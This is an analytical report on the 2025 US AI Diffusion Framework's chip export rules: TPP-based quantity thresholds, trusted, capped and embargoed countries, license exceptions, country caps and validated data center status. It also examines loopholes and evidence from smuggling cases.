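# Chip-quantity tiers in the 2025 US AI Diffusion Framework as a precedent for screening by compute volume

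## What was the AI Diffusion Framework, and how did it count computing power?

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was a US export regulation on advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, published it on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. For most countries, the checks on a chip buyer depended on how much computing power the buyer wanted. Small purchases needed a certification, larger ones needed a license that counted against a national cap, and the largest were open only to data center companies that the US government had vetted in advance. BIS never enforced any of the framework. It announced in May 2025 that it would drop the framework, and rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026 in *Addressing Remote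 Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about companies from China and other embargoed countries that use chips in foreign data centers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), notes that BIS kept an exception for companies that develop, make or store chips, as well as the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over chips made abroad.

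### Licenses, exceptions and presumptions

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the US Commerce Department to keep a Commerce Control List of sensitive items and require a license to export them, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. An export license permits a particular transaction. The seller applies, naming the buyer and the goods, and officials decide whether to approve it. The requirement also covers reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country.

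A license exception lets a seller who meets its written conditions ship without applying for a license, though meeting them may take a lot of paperwork. If no exception applies, officials review the application under a policy that BIS has stated beforehand. A presumption of approval means they grant the license unless they find a reason not to, while a presumption of denial means they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a presumption of denial as an automatic "no" in practice. The framework also had a stricter "policy of denial" for countries that had used up their caps.

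Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, has most of them made in Taiwan. US export law can still cover a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia because of the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a chip made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose equipment is such a product. Before 2025, the rule applied to advanced chips bound for particular groups of countries or for companies from embargoed countries. The framework extended it to advanced chips bound for any country, and that extension outlasted the framework.

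### From "which chip, and where?" to "how much?"

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, when it began to require a license to send certain advanced chips to China. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it changed the definition of a controlled chip and added destinations, including parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. The 2023 controls also required a license for any firm with its headquarters or a parent company in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the firm took delivery. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, counted 22 arms-embargoed countries, all subject to a presumption that license applications would be denied.

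The type of chip and its destination determined whether a seller needed a license, and quantity played almost no part. One chip for a Chinese laboratory raised the same legal question as ten thousand. This was because BIS had concluded that military and intelligence services in the countries it was worried about could use "even small quantities" of advanced chips. A company in Poland or Malaysia, meanwhile, could buy any number of chips without a license, provided that the order didn't involve a forbidden user or use.

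In 2025 BIS wrote that it had dealt with small sales to countries of concern and had studied how large sales to other countries affected US security. It decided to restrict quantities of chips sufficient to train the most advanced AI models. BIS was worried partly about diversion, in which chips sold to one buyer end up with another. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips they could not import. BIS also worried about theft, which it thought possible even at a vetted company in an allied country.

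The framework required a license for controlled chips going to any buyer in any country, then made exceptions. For close allies, the exceptions removed nearly all of the requirement. For China and the other embargoed countries, the strict existing rules stayed in place. For everyone else, treatment depended on the amount of computing power. BIS also justified the universal requirement as a way for the government to see where advanced chips were, who had them and what they were used for. The framework limited where people could build large computing clusters but added no restrictions on using AI models through an app or a programming interface.

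### Total processing performance

A rule that depends on quantity needs a unit. The framework's unit was total processing performance (TPP), which BIS had already been using to decide whether a single chip was powerful enough to control. The definition sits in the technical notes to entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, and it comes down to one multiplication:

TPP = peak dense operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

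The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, at some cost in precision, and the multiplication evens this out: a chip that does 8-bit arithmetic at exactly twice its 16-bit speed gets the same score either way. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. "Dense" excludes a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation and which roughly doubles the speeds that manufacturers advertise. (The legal text counts multiply-and-add steps and then doubles them. Manufacturers' figures already treat each such step as two operations, so nobody working from a data sheet needs to double anything.)

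Nvidia's H100 was the industry's benchmark chip when the framework appeared. Nvidia's data sheet for the standard server version lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without. Multiplying the lower figure by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. Its successor, the B200, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, according to Nvidia's server specifications. That gives it a TPP of about 36,000, so one B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

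A seller applying for a license added up the TPP of every chip in the order. A thousand H100s came to 15.8 million TPP, within the limit of 26.9 million that one buyer could receive in a year under the small-purchase exception. A thousand B200s came to 36 million, which exceeded that limit.

The framework counted a chip toward the total only if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its "performance density", roughly TPP per square millimeter of silicon, was at least 5.92. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, just meets the first threshold, with a TPP of 4,992. A separate exception allowed chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, to be exported to most of the world without using up any allowance.

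BIS set the cap in TPP rather than in chips because it wanted to limit the ability to train large models, which depends on how many operations a cluster can perform in the time available. CSIS's published conversions imply that Nvidia's GB300 has about 60,000 TPP, twelve times as much as the A100. A cap of 50,000 chips would therefore have allowed more computing power with each faster chip, under the same rule. A cap in TPP fixes the total computing power, so the number of chips allowed falls as chips get faster. By CSIS's figures, an allowance equal to 50,000 H100s covers about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s. This made the cap harder to game, but also tighter each year for a buyer who wanted to keep up with the leading developers.

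TPP is still a crude measure. It records a theoretical peak and leaves out memory and the connections between chips, both of which affect how fast a real cluster trains a model. BIS was aware that TPP omits memory. Sellers could ship certain less sensitive chips to embargoed countries after notifying the agency, and the framework added memory bandwidth to the details they had to supply, but none of the quantity thresholds used it.

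Counting only a chip's highest score can also overstate its computing power for some work. The GB300 scores 60,000 because Nvidia gave it unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic, about 15,000 trillion operations per second. Its 8-bit speed of about 5,000 trillion would score only 40,000. A developer training in 8-bit arithmetic would have had 60,000 counted against its allowance for each chip but been able to use only 40,000. This hardly matters when comparing purchases within one generation of chips, but it could matter under a three-year cap.

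### Three groups of countries

How much of this applied to a buyer depended on the buyer's country. The press and most law firms called the groups of countries tiers 1, 2 and 3. The terms trusted, capped and embargoed describe the same groups and avoid confusion with the quantity tiers, which were bands of computing power, each with its own level of checks.

The trusted countries were the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland), three were in East Asia (Japan, South Korea and Taiwan), and the others were Canada, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it chose them because their governments had taken measures against diversion and their business environment would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common interest of the United States and its partners. Companies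 based in these countries could generally buy chips for use inside the group without a license or a limit on quantity, once they certified that they would follow certain conditions.

The presumption of denial applied at any quantity to Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the embargoed countries, along with smaller states such as Eritrea and Nicaragua.

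All remaining countries were capped. This was by far the largest group and an odd one, with Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore in the same position as Yemen. It also included NATO members such as Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal. CSIS inferred that the list reflected an unofficial second test, whether a country could enforce export controls as strictly as the United States does. This is plausible and fits the first of BIS's two stated criteria, but BIS did not publish a country-by-country assessment with the framework that would confirm it.

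The framework considered both where a company was located and where its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the corporate group, had its headquarters. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Germany faced the same presumption of denial as a company in Shanghai. The German subsidiary of an Emirati group could not use the exception for trusted countries, because its parent was headquartered in a capped country. BIS was worried that foreign subsidiaries would be used to get around the rules. Without the parent test, a group from any country could have gained trusted status by registering a company in Dublin.

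The rules were less clear for an American cloud company that wanted to build in Malaysia. The exception for trusted countries covered only chips for sites inside those countries, so the company needed either a license or the status of a validated end user, a data center company that the government had vetted beforehand. Two paragraphs of the regulation overlapped on licenses. One gave a presumption of approval to any company with a parent in a trusted country, wherever the chips went, and the next applied the country cap to shipments into any capped country. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a question-and-answer web page from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), resolved part of this overlap by stating that chips BIS approved under an ordinary license counted against the host country's cap, while chips for validated companies did not.

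In addition to controlling chips, the framework required a license to export the weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work) of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. BIS would by default deny licenses for recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company outside the trusted countries.

### The quantity thresholds

The framework's main chip thresholds range from about 200 H100s in a single shipment to about 320,000 held by one company. The second column shows each TPP figure divided by 15,832 and rounded.

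| TPP | H100-equivalents | What the figure measured | What happened there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 200 | One shipment under the small-purchase exception | The seller had to notify BIS before shipping |
| 26.9 million | 1,700 | One buyer's purchases under that exception in a calendar year | The exception ran out |
| 253 million | 16,000 | Cumulative chips for one buyer under the exception for trusted countries | The seller had to send BIS the buyer's certification |
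| 790 million | 50,000 | Chips licensed to one capped country, 2025 to 2027 | Presumption of approval gave way to a policy of denial |
| 633 million, rising to 5.064 billion | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Chips held in one country by one company with national validated status, from early 2025 to 2027 | The company reached its ceiling for that country |

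## How much could a buyer get without a license, and what was still checked?

A buyer in a capped country could receive up to 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a license. These chips cost about $40 million, according to *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to BIS from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. At the usual eight per server, they would fill just over 200 servers. BIS considered this quantity well below what was needed to train the most advanced models and did not count it against the country cap.

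The limit was an annual total for each buyer, so a buyer could not get around it by placing several smaller orders. The White House's announcement of the framework, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and some news reports instead described it as a limit on the size of each order.

### From order to delivery

Section 740.29 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, sets the conditions. Suppose a hospital group in Poland ordered 300 H100s, about 4.7 million TPP, from an American server maker.

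The server maker would have to identify the buyer. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so all the hospitals in the group shared one allowance. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country could not use the exception anywhere in the world. The usual bans on exports to blacklisted companies and on exports for certain military and weapons uses also applied.

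The exception covered only direct sales, not sales through distributors or transfers within a country. A Polish dealer, for example, could not use it to import H100s and resell them to hospitals.

Before shipping, the server maker needed a signed certificate from the hospital group. The group had to acknowledge that the chips were coming under the exception, promise not to pass them on to a forbidden user or for a forbidden use, and certify that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP under the exception that year, counting chips from every seller.

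For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, the seller also had to email BIS in advance but did not have to wait for an answer. (Sellers of less sensitive chips to embargoed countries, by contrast, had to notify BIS at least 25 days ahead.) Within 30 days after the shipment, the server maker had to email BIS a copy of the certificate. If the hospital group used up its 26.9 million TPP, it had to tell BIS as soon as the last shipment arrived.

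When someone else would run the chips, an owner from a trusted country had the extra option of counting the purchase against the operator's allowance instead of its own. For example, an American firm could own servers at ten Brazilian universities and use each university's allowance. This suited equipment leasing, but it made the owner's total depend on how many operators it could find.

BIS published the regulation with a long explanatory preamble. The wording of the two differs in several places, and the regulation is the binding text.

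| Point | Preamble | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as the buyer | The entity that owns the chips | The ultimate parent with ultimate ownership of the chips |
| What the buyer certifies about its total | It has not reached the limit, and this order will not take it over | It has not reached the limit |
| Resellers | No exports through distributors | Exports go "directly" to the buyer, with no mention of distributors |
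| Advance notice | Shipments of more than 3.2 million TPP | Shipments "with an aggregate TPP of 3,200,000" |

The gap in the certificate matters most. A buyer that had received 26 million TPP could truthfully sign the regulation's version of the certificate while ordering another 10 million. The delivery would break the annual limit, but the seller would have no way of knowing. Under the version that the Bureau of Industry and Security described in its preamble, the buyer would have had to lie to place the same order.

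The regulation's wording does not let subsidiaries count as separate buyers, so a group can't multiply its allowance by setting up more of them. The two versions of the rule on resellers are probably compatible, because the "intermediate consignees" that the regulation allows are normally agents, such as freight forwarders, that handle goods without buying them. The last difference looks like loose drafting, since a literal reading would require notice only of a shipment of exactly 3.2 million TPP. BIS also got the exception's name wrong in one paragraph, calling it "License Exception TPP".

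### Buyers in trusted countries

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) let companies in trusted countries buy chips without a quantity limit. The buyer signed a certificate once, instead of for every order. In it, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to forbidden users, or to companies from outside the trusted countries, without permission from BIS, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most powerful models. After that, the seller only had to tell the buyer in writing, with each shipment, that the chips came under the exception.

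The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's cumulative purchases reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. A French company could therefore build a cluster of 15,000 H100s, worth about $350 million at Anthropic's price, before BIS received any certificate. A paragraph later in the regulation limits the filing requirement to buyers at the 253 million mark, and the preamble likewise refers to "certain large orders", although the opening paragraph, read alone, would require every certificate to go to BIS before the first export.

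The count toward 253 million TPP did not reset each calendar year. But BIS defined the buyer as the company that owned the chips, not its ultimate parent, and the certificate did not require a total. If the French company bought 5,000 H100s from each of four sellers, it would pass 253 million TPP, but none of the sellers could tell from its own records. This flaw was less serious than it would have been in a capped country, because passing the threshold changed what BIS got to read but did not limit how many chips the company could have.

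A German subsidiary of an Emirati group could not use the AIA license exception because of its parent's location. It could still use the small-purchase exception, but it had to share the annual allowance with the rest of the group.

### One group, four sellers

A hypothetical group has a parent company in Malaysia and subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand and Poland, all capped countries. In one calendar year, the subsidiaries order from four sellers that have no dealings with one another, and each order arrives in a single shipment.

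| Month | Seller | Subsidiary | Chips | TPP of the order | Group's total for the year | Advance notice to BIS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | A | Malaysia | 600 H100s | 9.50 million | 9.50 million | Yes |
| May | B | Thailand | 500 H100s | 7.92 million | 17.42 million | Yes |
| August | C | Poland | 150 H100s | 2.37 million | 19.79 million | No |
| November | D | Malaysia | 200 B200s | 7.20 million | 26.99 million | Yes |

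The November order would take the group 90,000 TPP over the limit of 26.9 million. Seller D could ship 197 of the B200s under the exception and would need a license for the other three. No single subsidiary's purchases come close to the limit, and neither do any single seller's sales to the group.

The parent could see the total if it kept proper records. Seller D would know only about its own 200 chips and have a certificate in which the parent truthfully declared that it had not yet received 26.9 million TPP.

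BIS would know more than any seller, but its information would be incomplete. By November it would have three certificates from the group and advance notice of the shipments from A, B and D. The certificate's prescribed wording covered the type of chip but not the number, so officials could not add up a buyer's total from certificates alone. A buyer could also avoid advance notices by splitting its full allowance into nine shipments of fewer than 190 H100s each. Sellers had to email both the notices and the certificates to the same address with the subject line "LPP Shipment".

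Officials could also check the certificates against export declarations. Exporters had to enter the code C75 for these shipments in the government's electronic filing system, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *New BIS License Type C75* (2025), so an official could search for the code and compare quantities. But exporters file these declarations only for goods leaving the United States, and many AI servers go straight from factories in Asia to customers elsewhere in Asia. BIS promised to publish updates on how much of the country caps remained, but did not promise to tell sellers how much of a buyer's allowance was left.

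### December 31 and January 1

The allowance reset every January. A buyer could receive 1,699 H100s on December 31 and another 1,699 the next day, a total of 53.8 million TPP, with truthful certificates for both deliveries. A limit over any twelve consecutive months would have prevented this.

It is unclear which year's limit applied to shipments in transit at New Year. BIS limited the exports that sellers made to a buyer in a calendar year, but it defined the running total as the chips that the buyer received in that year. Servers that left Texas on December 30 and reached Warsaw on January 4 could count toward either year.

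Because the allowance reset each year, a buyer that took all of it in 2025, 2026 and 2027 could have accumulated 80.7 million TPP, about 5,100 H100s. This is a tenth of the cap for a whole country over the same three years. BIS also did not limit the number of buyers in a country, so ten companies that each took the full allowance every year would have received 807 million TPP between them, more than the country cap of 790 million. None of it would have counted against the cap.

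This would matter a great deal to a government worried about large training runs if one owner secretly controlled all ten, but hardly at all if they were separate businesses, because their chips would then be in ten places under ten managements.

### Shell companies

A dishonest corporate group could avoid adding up its subsidiaries' purchases by registering several companies with no visible connection to each other and having each sign a certificate. Each company would then look like its own ultimate parent. The certificate required names and a signature, but not a list of owners or the address where the chips would run.

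Setting up a shell company online takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, but uncovering its activities can take years, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Six shell companies, each using its full allowance, could have obtained 10,000 H100s in a year. Registering them might have cost tens of thousands of dollars, compared with about $235 million for the chips.

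Sellers had little reason to check whether a signed certificate was accurate. CNAS points out that exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, which encourages them to check no more than they must. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew about a violation, but it was reportedly reluctant to do so.

Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls with Key Recommendations* described the loophole as repeated purchases just under the threshold. A single buyer could not exceed the limit this way, because it applied to the buyer's total purchases from all sellers each year. But purchases could still be split among several nominal buyers.

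Even so, the exception was stricter than what came before it. Until then, a shell company in Malaysia could order any number of chips without signing anything for BIS. Under the exception, its orders would have produced certificates, which officials could have searched for new companies with no business history or for repeated signatories. BIS probably hadn't prepared for the volume. It estimated that the whole framework would add 800 submissions, which looks low given that every small shipment needed its own certificate.

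### Evidence from smuggling cases

Chip smuggling to China is large, but nobody knows exactly how large. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The research group Epoch AI later estimated a total of about 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million (*Diversion and resale*, 2026). Both estimates start from reported cases and then make an educated guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

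Epoch AI's list of twelve reported diversion cases gives some idea of how much passed through buyers small enough to use the exception. Only four involve fewer than 1,700 H100-equivalents. One concerns about 1,600 H100s, another 400 of the older A100s, and the other two a Shenzhen merchant with 60 chips and a college student with six. Together they total about 1,750 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the 282,000 on the list. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the total: an alleged scheme by employees of the American server maker Supermicro, and chips that appear to be missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Many of the allegations on the list remain unproven.

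This is evidence against the idea that small purchases were the main source of smuggled chips, but it is weaker than it looks because investigators and journalists are more likely to notice a $2.5 billion scheme than a $10 million one. Smugglers also had no legal reason to stay under 1,700 chips in 2024 and 2025, because no limit was in force, though they did have some practical reasons to keep orders small. For example, one broker's order of 2,400 H100s was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. A legal limit would have given smugglers another reason to split their orders, so we can infer little from past cases about how they would have behaved under the framework.

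CNAS modeled two main smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers or chip companies, and send some of them on to China. The framework would have obstructed both. Resellers could not have supplied the shell companies under the small-purchase exception, and the cloud companies would soon have exceeded the exception's limit and needed a license or validated status. Smugglers could have responded by having shell companies buy small amounts directly from exporters using false certificates.

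They could also have bought inside the United States. A domestic sale is not an export, so section 740.29 would not have applied until the chips left the country. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). At Anthropic's price, that sum would buy more than seven full annual allowances.

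The case of the 400 A100s involved a company in Tampa, Florida, registered as a real estate business. It is one of four federal cases, worth $974 million in total, summarized in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026). In all four, front companies bought the chips legally from US suppliers, and intermediaries diverted them later. Limits on foreign buyers do not apply to those initial domestic purchases. A CBS News investigation also found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

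### Proposals to lower the limit

Anthropic wanted the government to keep the framework but lower the limit on small purchases allowed without a license. It suggested this in March 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls Conditions* (2025), and again in its April comment to BIS and a blog post, *Securing America's Compute Advantage*. The company accepted that the exception served legitimate business but thought the limit was high enough to help smugglers. It did not propose a number, and recommended that the four members of the government's End-User Review Committee choose one.

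Much of the evidence in Anthropic's comment has little to do with purchases of this size. A fraud case in Singapore involved $390 million of servers, nearly ten times a full annual allowance. A South Korean company sent 53,000 chips worth $12 million to China, but at about $230 each, they were far too cheap to be data center AI chips. The smuggler with a fake pregnancy bump was carrying ordinary Intel processors. Nvidia, which had its own sales at stake, dismissed Anthropic's stories as "tall tales", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning 'Tall Tales' About Chip Restrictions*. Anthropic's point about shell companies is stronger, and the CNAS research supports it.

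The Trump administration was also considering a lower limit. In late April 2025, Karen Freifeld of Reuters cited one source in *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules* who said the new cutoff might be 500 H100s. Some former officials favored a similar figure or stricter rules on checking customers, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. Another law firm, Jenner & Block, listed removing the low-volume exceptions altogether as a possibility in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS dropped the framework before making any of these changes.

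A limit of 500 H100s, about 7.9 million TPP, would have raised the number of shell companies needed to buy 10,000 H100s in a year from six to twenty. The extra registration fees would be trivial next to the price of the chips, but the buyer would have to get past more sellers' checks and would leave more certificates for BIS to compare. On Epoch AI's list, only one case, of 1,600 H100s, falls between the two limits.

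A limit of 500 would have burdened honest buyers who wanted between 500 and 1,700 H100s. Each would have needed a license, with a purchase order and an official review, and its chips would have counted against the country cap. Once data center companies had used up the cap, a university could have faced a policy of denial for a cluster that BIS considered harmless. The White House said the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were below 1,700, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations. It gave no breakdown by size, so it's hard to say how many buyers the lower limit would have affected.

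CNAS suggested that BIS require notification whenever anyone exports or reexports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership. Small buyers could still have bought chips, and officials would have had a record of resales, which a lower limit on the first purchase would not provide.

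## How did the country caps and the status for validated data centers work?

A buyer in a capped country that wanted more than about 1,700 H100s in a year needed a license, and the chips on that license counted against a national cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave each capped country the same cap of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. Officials would presume approval until a country reached its cap and follow a policy of denial afterwards. A data center company could get more chips by becoming a validated end user. Its purchases then no longer needed individual licenses or counted against the cap, but it had to meet detailed security conditions and let US officials audit its records and facilities.

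### Getting a license

Every application had to include a purchase order or an equivalent contract. The contract could be conditional on the license, but it had to cover an actual sale, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. Applicants had to file separately for each capped country. Most export licenses last four years, but licenses for AI chips would generally last one year, unless the applicant asked for longer and BIS agreed.

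These requirements made it harder to hoard a country's allowance, because a company needed a seller and a contract that would bind it once the license was granted. Without them, it could have applied for 50,000 H100s in the first week and kept its rivals out while it looked for money and customers. But BIS counted chips against the allowance when it licensed them, not when they arrived, and the regulation has no procedure for restoring the allowance if a license expired unused.

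### What counted against the cap

| Chips in a capped country | Did they count? |
|---|---|
| Licensed from 2025 on | Yes |
| Exported before 2025 | No |
| Bought under the small-purchase exception | No |
| Received by a company with validated status | No |
| Held by chip and server makers under the manufacturing exception | No |
| Licensed, then lost, broken, moved away or resold | No longer, according to the preamble |

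Resale makes sense in the last row even when the chips stay in the country, because the new owner would normally have needed a license too, and the chips would then have counted again.

The credit for lost and broken chips has a weaker legal basis than the other rows. BIS described it in the preamble and included it in the regulation for companies with national validated status, but left it out of the paragraph that set the country caps. BIS also created no standard report for ordinary licensees to list their broken chips. To apply the credit, it would have needed to add a reporting condition to individual licenses or rely on owners to report voluntarily.

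The preamble is also inconsistent about the period the cap covers. One passage describes 790 million TPP as a cumulative maximum through the end of 2027, but a later one has BIS adding up the TPP licensed to each country "in a given calendar year". If the cap had reset every January, a country could have received 2.37 billion TPP over three years, about 150,000 H100s. The regulation itself requires BIS to count "cumulatively beginning in 2025" and specifies that the figure is not added to earlier years' amounts, so the calendar-year wording was probably a drafting mistake. BIS set no figure for 2028 or later, and planned to review the caps every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

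Because only licensed chips counted toward the caps, the caps also affected countries unevenly in early 2025. Sellers did not have to comply with the framework until May 15, so a company in Portugal could still import chips without a license before then, and those chips would not have counted. In the parts of the Middle East and Central Asia where the 2023 controls already required licenses, chips under new licenses would have counted from January.

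The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a "Country Allocation Dashboard" on its website, listing each country's cap and the TPP licensed so far, so that buyers could see how much remained. BIS last updated it on January 15, 2025, the day it published the framework. Even with an up-to-date version, applicants could not have known how much would remain for them, because the dashboard counted only licenses already granted, not applications under review. Two companies could have seen the same 100 million TPP remaining and both signed contracts for it.

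### Three applicants and one cap

Suppose that three organizations in Portugal, a capped country, applied for licenses, and that BIS had licensed nothing there before.

| Applicant | Order | TPP of the order | Running total | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company, June 2025 | 20,000 H100s | 316.6 million | 316.6 million | 473.4 million |
| Telecom company, January 2026 | 10,000 B200s | 360.0 million | 676.6 million | 113.4 million |
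| University consortium, September 2026 | 8,000 H100s | 126.7 million | 803.3 million | 13.3 million too little |

The cloud company and the telecom company would have received their licenses under the presumption of approval. The university consortium's order would have exceeded the cap. BIS did not say whether it would refuse such an order or license part of it, so the safest course would have been a new contract for 7,160 H100s, which would have just fit under the cap. The consortium could then have bought the other 840 under the small-purchase exception, since 840 is about half of one year's allowance.

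From that point until the end of 2027, any buyer in Portugal that wanted more than the small-purchase exception allowed would face a policy of denial. Licenses counted against the cap in the order BIS granted them, and no rule reserved room for universities, hospitals or late applicants.

If the cloud company gained validated status in 2027, any new chips it bought would no longer count against Portugal's cap. It's less clear whether the 20,000 H100s it already had would still count. On its website, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a company that moves from ordinary licenses to national validated status, and said that the company's separate allowance "will no longer count against the country TPP allocation". This could mean that the company's earlier chips would also come off the country's total, which would free 317 million TPP for other Portuguese buyers, or only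 that its future chips would not be added to that total.

### The same cap for India and Estonia

A country's cap did not depend on its size. India has about 1.4 billion people and Estonia about 1.4 million, so the cap allowed one H100 for every 28,000 Indians and one for every 28 Estonians. At the price Anthropic gave BIS, a full cap of H100s would have cost about $1.2 billion, which is nearly 3% of Estonia's annual GDP and about 0.03% of India's. Estonia would have struggled to use its full allowance, while a few large orders could have used up India's.

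BIS counted chips against the cap of the country they went to. India could not have used the unused part of Estonia's cap to import more chips itself, but an Indian company could have applied to put chips in Estonia. The framework did not limit how many countries' caps one company could draw on with ordinary licenses.

An equal cap made some sense, because BIS wanted to keep clusters big enough to train the most advanced models out of countries it did not fully trust, and a cluster of 50,000 chips can do the same work in a small country as in a large one. But BIS limited each country's total rather than the size of each cluster. Twenty Indian companies that each got a license for about 2,500 H100s would have used up India's cap without building anything close to a frontier cluster, while one Estonian company could have put all 50,000 in a single building, with a presumption that its license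 would be approved. A limit on each site or owner would have matched BIS's concern better, although shell companies could have evaded a limit on owners.

### Assurances between governments

A government could raise its country's cap by promising the United States that it would protect advanced chips in a way consistent with US security interests. If US officials found the promise adequate, BIS would add the country to a list and could as much as double its cap, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s). The list was empty when BIS published the framework.

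The doubling was a maximum, so a government could give assurances and receive a smaller increase. BIS didn't publish a model agreement or say how large an increase each measure would bring. A company could try to start the process by asking for more than the cap in its license application and naming officials in its government for BIS to contact.

In the example above, a doubled cap would have left Portugal room for all three orders and another 49,000 H100s. The same cap would have allowed India one H100 for every 14,000 people. A country that expected to need several hundred thousand chips needed companies with validated status, because assurances could only double its cap.

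### How validated status began

Before BIS extended its validated end user program to AI, the program let approved companies in China and India receive certain controlled goods without a license for each shipment. On October 2, 2024, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) opened the program to data centers in countries where AI chips needed a license, other than those under a US arms embargo.

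A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, chaired by Commerce, decided who got the status, according to BIS's announcement of the change. Other agencies could join when appropriate. For a data center to get the status, the host country's government also had to approach the Commerce and State Departments with assurances that the chips would be used safely and securely.

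The 2024 program had no standard table of quantities. If the committee approved a company, BIS would send it a letter listing the permitted goods and any conditions. Officials would adapt the conditions to the risks of the case. The company might have to bar people who worked for blacklisted organizations, accept inspections, or limit how much computing power it rented to customers from countries of concern.

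Three and a half months later, the framework divided this status into a national and a universal version. BIS added numerical limits to each and listed their shared conditions in a new supplement to the regulations. Because the framework required a license for AI chips in every country, the status now mattered for large data centers almost everywhere.

### National status

National status let a company install up to a set amount of computing power in one country. Any company from outside the embargoed countries could apply, including one from a trusted country. A company needed a separate authorization for each country where it wanted to operate under this status.

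The ceiling rose every quarter until the start of 2027:

| Quarter | Ceiling per company per country, in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633 million | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949.5 million | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1.266 billion | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1.583 billion | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1.899 billion | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2.690 billion | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3.482 billion | 220,000 |
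| 2026, fourth | 4.273 billion | 270,000 |
| 2027, all four | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

Each figure was a limit on the total a company could have installed at that time. A company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add only 20,000 in the first quarter of 2026, when the limit was 120,000. BIS intended the ceilings to stay about a year behind the clusters that the most advanced models would need.

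In the first quarter of 2025, one company could in theory have received 50,000 H100s under the country cap through ordinary licenses, but only 40,000 with national status. By the second quarter, the ceiling for national status was no longer lower than the country cap. Several companies could hold the status in one country, each with its own ceiling, so four of them could have had 1.28 million H100-equivalents between them by 2027. A company with national status in several countries had no combined ceiling either.

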